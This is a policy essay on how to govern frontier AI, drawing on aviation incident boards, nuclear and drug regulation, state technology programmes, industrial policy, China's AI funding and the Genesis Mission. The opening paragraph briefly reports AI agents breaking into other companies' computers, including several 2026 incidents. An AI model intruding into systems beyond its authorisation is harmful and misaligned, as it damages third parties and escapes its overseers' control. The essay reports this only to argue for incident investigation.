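Break-ins by AI agents into other companies' computers are the best candidates for aviation's methods. The harm is visible, investigators can often trace it, and several incidents in 2026 did little lasting damage. An independent board could investigate each one and publish the causes, so Google could learn from a mistake at OpenAI. Engineers could report near misses without losing their jobs. Existing laws do little of this, and California's definition of a reportable incident may have left out all four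 of Anthropic's break-ins.

A model that helps someone make a pandemic virus is a harder case because there might be no minor outbreaks to learn from. Officials would have to rely on laboratory tests and expert estimates, as nuclear regulators do for accidents that have never happened. The American nuclear industry's experience shows that when regulators have little evidence from accidents, the first bad one can lead them to rewrite the rules for everybody at once. Congress could reduce that danger by deciding in advance what officials may do after an AI disaster, and for how long.

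Companies keep changing their models, so ongoing inspection would also suit AI better than a single decision before release. However, a model whose weights anyone can download has to be safe enough when it is released.

Both sides of the debate choose convenient examples. People who favour markets cite Peltzman's finding that stricter drug rules reduced the number of new drugs, the cost of American reactors, the Civil Aeronautics Board and GDPR. People who want more state control cite thalidomide and safe air travel. Both sides leave out the failure of light regulation to stop American companies selling leaded petrol for cars for about seventy years, although doctors had warned about it in the 1920s. They also leave out the failure of a powerful licensing agency, the FDA, which approved the opioid OxyContin in 1995 with a label suggesting that its slow release might reduce abuse.

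The evidence also has gaps that affect both sides of the debate. Economists can count the apps that left a store, but they can't easily count the inventions nobody started or the disasters a rule prevented. A fairer comparison would list every licensing system a country created over some period before looking at how any of them turned out.

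## What state-directed technology programmes achieved

People also choose convenient examples when they argue about state technology programmes, in which the government picks a technology and pays for it. Supporters of a national AI project cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, and opponents cite Concorde. This table puts four famous successes beside three famous failures, with approximate costs in the money of the time:

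| Programme | Years | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | 1942–45 | $2 billion | Atomic bombs within three years |
| Apollo (US) | 1961–72 | $25 billion | Six landings on the Moon |
| ARPANET (US) | 1966–90 | $1 million to start | A computer network that grew into the internet |
| Operation Warp Speed (US) | 2020–21 | $18 billion by the end of 2020 | Two authorised Covid-19 vaccines within seven months |
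| Concorde (UK and France) | 1962–2003 | More than £1 billion to develop | A supersonic airliner, of which airlines flew only 14 |
| Fifth Generation computers (Japan) | 1982–92 | $400 million | Working prototypes with almost no commercial use |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation (US) | 1980–86 | Up to $88 billion planned, a small fraction spent | A few plants, far short of the target of 500,000 barrels a day |

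### What separated the successes from the failures

Most of the successful programmes had a goal that engineers could test, such as whether a bomb explodes or how many people in a vaccine trial fall ill. Concorde also met a clear goal, carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound, but it lacked buyers. The American government was the only customer for the atomic bomb, and it ordered hundreds of millions of vaccine doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Concorde's makers had to sell airlines a noisy aircraft that burned a lot of fuel and had about 100 seats, and only the British and French national airlines took any.

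Japan's trade ministry set a vaguer goal for its Fifth Generation project. It wanted computers that could reason, and it bet on special machines that ran many steps of a logic program in parallel. Ordinary chips improved so quickly that the special machines soon had little advantage, and most later progress in AI came from neural networks. The project is the closest precedent for officials choosing a method for AI, and it shows them choosing badly. Many private investors also bet on rule-based AI in the 1980s, but the ministry's bet occupied researchers from most of Japan's big computer companies at once.

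A programme that funds several methods can succeed even if some of them fail. The Manhattan Project tried different ways of making bomb material at the same time. Warp Speed backed six vaccines that used three technologies. If each vaccine had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was 95% (1 − 0.6⁶). Vaccines that share a technology can fail for the same reason, so the true figure would have been lower, but still well above 40%.

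Funding several methods only helps if someone is willing to drop the failures. In July 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos dropped a plutonium bomb design after finding that it would go off too early, and reorganised the laboratory around a different one. Britain found it much harder to leave Concorde. Its 1962 treaty with France had no withdrawal clause, and when a new British government wanted to cancel in 1964, it feared that France would sue. Congress stopped funding a rival American airliner in 1971, after spending about $1 billion.

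The Synthetic Fuels Corporation looks better by this standard. Its planners assumed that oil would stay expensive enough for fuel made from coal and shale to compete. Oil prices fell and the programme failed, but Congress abolished the corporation before it had spent most of the money originally planned.

Stopping a programme that is succeeding is harder than dropping a method that isn't. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for that reason. This suggests that an emergency pause planned for a national AI project may be hard to carry out.

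ARPANET fits the pattern least well. A Pentagon research agency wanted the scientists it funded to share computers, and it started small, without racing a rival. In the early 1970s it offered the network to AT&T, which turned it down. ARPANET is good evidence that the state can usefully fund something companies don't want yet, but weaker evidence for taking over something that several companies are already racing to build.

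People remember these seven programmes because of how they ended, so the sample can't show how often state projects succeed. Economists have tried to get better evidence by comparing places, industries or inventions that received public money with similar ones that didn't.

### Wartime research and the Moon race

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) used more than 2,000 contracts to pay companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and many other problems. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used data on every invention OSRD funded to compare places and technologies that received a lot of this work with those that received little. Those that received a lot developed into technology clusters, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

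The agency chose contractors who were already good, so some of these places would probably have grown anyway. Comparing their pre-war growth with growth elsewhere reduces that problem but can't remove it, because officials might also have chosen fields that were about to grow quickly.

The study is better evidence on funding research than on directing an industry. Officials decided which military problems the contractors should solve, but the government closed OSRD after the war and companies went back to choosing their own products. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat note that people who want to repeat the wartime effort often invoke the Manhattan Project, although OSRD's broader effort included dozens of other programmes. They think parts of OSRD's approach are still useful in a crisis, but warn against generalising too far from the war.

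The Moon race gives a less encouraging result. NASA gave contracts to companies that were already good at space technology, so their later growth might have had little to do with its money. To address this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties were already working on them. Using data from 1947 to 1992, they compared the growth of these industries with that of others before and after the race began.

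Companies that received NASA's money grew by 35% to 50% in employment and other measures, relative to places and industries without the technology, Kantor told the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But they didn't become much more productive, and other nearby industries didn't benefit. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about $0.30. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with $0.60 to $0.80 for government spending in general.

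The exact figure is uncertain. A 2023 draft of the same study, Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot*, put the increase at $1.60 for each dollar, more than five times as much. But the draft also used a higher benchmark for ordinary government spending, of up to $2. In both versions, the space programme stimulated the economy no more than other spending would have.

Both versions could miss some of the benefits. According to the draft, the analysis leaves out NASA's own research centres, its spending at universities, and effects outside manufacturing. Comparing counties also can't reveal a benefit that reached all of them. For example, NASA and the Air Force bought most of the first integrated circuits, which helped companies learn to make them cheaply, and the resulting computers were on sale everywhere.

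Kantor attributes the small effects to NASA mostly combining ideas that already existed. Whalley concludes that people should judge such a programme by how much they value its mission. By that standard, Apollo might have been worth its cost to someone who wanted to beat the Soviet Union, but its supporters couldn't also count on faster growth. The same would apply to a military national AI project. If it kept its models secret, the military advantage would have to justify nearly the whole cost.

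Research with a broader purpose seems to bring larger economic gains. The economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate that non-defence government research produced 20% to 25% of all American productivity growth since the Second World War, according to Trade & Industry Development's *Government-Funded R&D Leads To Long-Term Economic Growth*. Research can take decades to affect productivity, and many other things change in the meantime, so this effect is much harder to establish than growth in one county. But if the estimate is roughly right, it favours funding a lot of open research, including on AI, over one large engineering project.

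### The public and private genome efforts

The Human Genome Project is a rare case of a state programme with a private rival. The public project began in 1990 and planned to finish sequencing human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 Craig Venter's new company, Celera, said it would do so within three years. The public project brought its deadline forward to 2003 and promised an earlier draft, and many observers credited Celera with the speed-up. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at its draft, and the public project finished in April 2003.

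Public laboratories had to post new sequences online within 24 hours, while Celera charged companies substantial fees for its data and required them to negotiate a licence for any product based on it. Celera lost control over each gene once the public project had sequenced it.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this difference to measure how much keeping the data private held back later research and the development of diagnostic tests. Of 27,882 genes, Celera controlled 1,682 for up to two years. By 2009 those genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

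Celera's genes might have been less interesting to researchers, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased once Celera lost control of it, and whether genes that Celera controlled for longer attracted less research. She concluded that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The restrictions still mattered years afterwards, even though everyone had known that the data would be free by 2003.

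This doesn't show that the public would have been better off without Celera. If the company made the public project finish two years early, all the research that used the genome could start sooner, which might outweigh the loss on 6% of genes. Williams suggests that the government could have paid Celera a lump sum for its data instead of letting it charge for access.

The genome race is better evidence for a public AI project that competes with companies than for one that replaces them. The benefit of open data carries over less easily to AI. A scientist who downloads a gene sequence can't do much harm with it, but publishing a frontier model's weights would also give them to people who want to make a virus or break into a bank.

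### When governments choose industries

Industrial policy means government efforts to change which industries a country has. Economists used to be mostly hostile to it because early studies found that industries with more subsidies or protection tended to perform worse. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) explains why those studies proved little. A government that gives money to its friends will support weak industries, but so will one that gives money where markets work worst, and those industries will still lag behind if it can fix only part of the problem. The same pattern would appear in both countries, so it can't show whether the support helped.

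Newer studies use cases where something other than an industry's prospects decided who got help. Napoleon's blockade of British goods protected some French regions from competition more than others. The better-protected regions built more mechanised cotton mills and kept their advantage after the blockade ended. In the 1970s, South Korea promoted steel, chemicals and other heavy industries because its leaders wanted to make their own weapons. The industries it supported increased their output and productivity, as did the companies that bought from them. The World Bank had refused to fund the projects, so either the Korean government saw something that outside experts had missed or it was lucky.

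Juhász and colleagues think the Korean programme was almost certainly an exception. A study of steel policies across many countries found that these policies hurt the exports of steel-using industries in developing countries. North American shipbuilders protected from British competition switched from wood to metal, but showed little sign of being able to compete abroad.

The newer method is also limited because it measures what happens when help reaches an industry more or less by accident. It can show that support sometimes works, but not that a particular government will choose well. Critics can still argue that politicians will help their donors, and supporters that officials will choose better than chance.

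South Korea was also catching up. Its officials knew what modern steel mills looked like because Japan already had them. Nobody has built the AI systems that a national project would aim for, so the officials directing it would be more like Japan's computer planners in 1982 than South Korea's planners in 1973.

Juhász and colleagues argue that a government doesn't have to pick winners every time, but it does have to be able to withdraw support from projects that fail. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to both Solyndra, a solar company, and Tesla. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and Tesla became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Some failures are normal in any set of risky investments. The worse mistake was that officials kept backing Solyndra long after it was clear the company wouldn't be viable. Their review recommends setting clear benchmarks in advance, monitoring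 companies closely and deciding how to withdraw support. A single national AI project would make withdrawal difficult, because closing the only project would also end the country's attempt to compete.

### Whether frontier AI resembles the Manhattan Project

The cost alone makes a national AI project different from earlier programmes. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. NASA's whole budget, of which Apollo was only part, peaked in 1966 at about $51 billion in 2021 dollars, by Kantor and Whalley's figures, or a little over $60 billion in today's money. The four companies planned to spend about twelve times as much in one year as NASA did at its peak.

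The American economy is also much bigger now, but $725 billion is still about 2.3% of national income, about three times the share NASA received in the mid-1960s (just over 0.7%). At its peak, NASA received 4.4% of the federal budget, and the same share today would be about $300 billion.

These comparisons exaggerate what a state project would need, because the companies also build data centers for shopping, email and thousands of business customers. But a project that needed only a tenth as much would still cost more than $70 billion a year, above NASA's peak budget, and Congress would have to approve the money every year.

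A secret project would also give up much of the revenue that helps private laboratories pay for their next models. Ball argues that winning the AI race requires spreading frontier AI quickly through the economy to make ordinary companies more productive, and that nationalization would restrict that spread. State funding alone needn't restrict it. The American military built the GPS satellites, for example, and lets anyone use their signals for free. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle. After the Second World War, Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly, and private companies couldn't own reactors until it changed the law in 1954.

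Another difference is the field's reliance on foreign researchers. Ball estimates that they make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, and other evidence is consistent with this. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Some of them will have since become American citizens. But a project that excluded everyone with ties to China could lose a large part of the field's best researchers, and some might go back and work for its rival.

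The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues instead that the Manhattan Project worked because of talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying this lesson while the United States risks forgetting it. If that is right, the United States would imitate the project better by offering researchers visas and reliable grants than by building a secret laboratory.

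Comparisons with nuclear weapons are common in American policy. Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks the comparison helps in one respect, because it draws attention to how much depends on one person. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually help people harm millions. Many Americans are uncomfortable with the president's power too, so giving the president the decision about AI wouldn't solve the problem she describes.

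The comparison with nuclear weapons fails to account for how AI causes harm. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader uses it, but most of the damage from a released AI model comes later, when some of its many users misuse it. Governments also never had to decide whether to let the public use and improve nuclear weapons. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University, adds that treating AI as a sudden catastrophe like a nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

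The Manhattan Project also had a clear end point, a working bomb. There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence, and a laboratory that passed one could immediately start on something better. Secrecy did not keep the American lead for long either. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the project, tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. A four-year lead could make a state AI project worthwhile, but its supporters should expect to lose that lead eventually and should say what they would do with the time.

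### China's mixture of state money and private laboratories

China is the best current test of state direction. The state registers models, guides companies informally and pays for chip factories. In August 2025 it set a target for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% of their potential market by 2027. But the test is only partial, because private companies have chosen how to build most of the leading models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early research, and Alibaba developed its Qwen models inside an online shopping and cloud business.

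Chinese AI companies do well with comparatively little private investment. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they invested in China. Yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. The leading models score about 1,500, so the gap is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

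This comparison doesn't show that the state gets better value than the market, because there are other explanations. The gap may be larger in hacking or research than in users' votes on ordinary questions. Chinese companies can learn from American models and published research, which costs less than discovering everything first. The investment figures also leave out most government money and much of what big companies spend from their own profits. Laboratories in both countries have released new models since March, so the gap may have changed.

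Some of the missing money comes from government venture funds, which buy stakes in young companies. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman estimated that these funds invested about $184 billion in Chinese AI companies from 2000 to 2023, or nearly $8 billion a year on average. Adding that much would still leave Chinese investment far below American investment.

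The government funds spread their money over more of the country than private investors did, and backed companies that looked weaker at first than those private investors chose. The government-backed companies then grew faster, and private investors often followed the government's lead. This is some evidence that officials can find promising companies that others overlook. But a small, weak company can double in size more easily than a strong one, and a company with a local government as its shareholder may get contracts for that reason. The study covers thousands of ordinary AI businesses, so we can learn little from it about whether officials could run a frontier laboratory.

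China's state money has also paid for some large failures. In Wuhan, a local government helped fund Hongxin, which planned to spend about $18 billion on advanced chip factories but ran out of money in 2020 without producing any chips commercially. DeepSeek became famous without having been one of the state's chosen champions. China's experience therefore supports public spending on infrastructure and many small bets more than it supports officials choosing the winning laboratory. China is the main rival of the United States and has no state project, which is a reason to doubt that the United States needs one to compete.

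### The Genesis Mission

The United States already has a public AI programme that leaves private laboratories in charge of their own models. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories with AI systems, and use them to work on problems such as fusion power, new materials and the electricity grid. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

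Despite the comparison, Genesis is more like OSRD, because the government chooses the scientific problems and companies and laboratories supply much of the technology. The department announced more than $320 million of funding that December, about 0.04% of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026. That figure excludes the supercomputers the department already owned and any later grants.

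The small scale means that a failure would be cheap, but also that the government depends on its partners for the most capable models, as NASA depended on contractors for 90% of its workforce in 1965. However, NASA was by far the biggest customer for a Moon rocket, while the Department of Energy is a minor customer for AI, so it would have little influence over a company's decision to change its terms or withdraw a model.

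The order required the department to show the system working on at least one problem within 270 days. A demonstration is easier to arrange than a useful discovery, so a better test would be whether scientists with access to Genesis solve problems faster than similar scientists without it. The department could find out by using a lottery to choose which research teams get access a year before the others. That would avoid the main difficulty in the studies of OSRD and NASA, where officials sent the money to people who were already likely to succeed.
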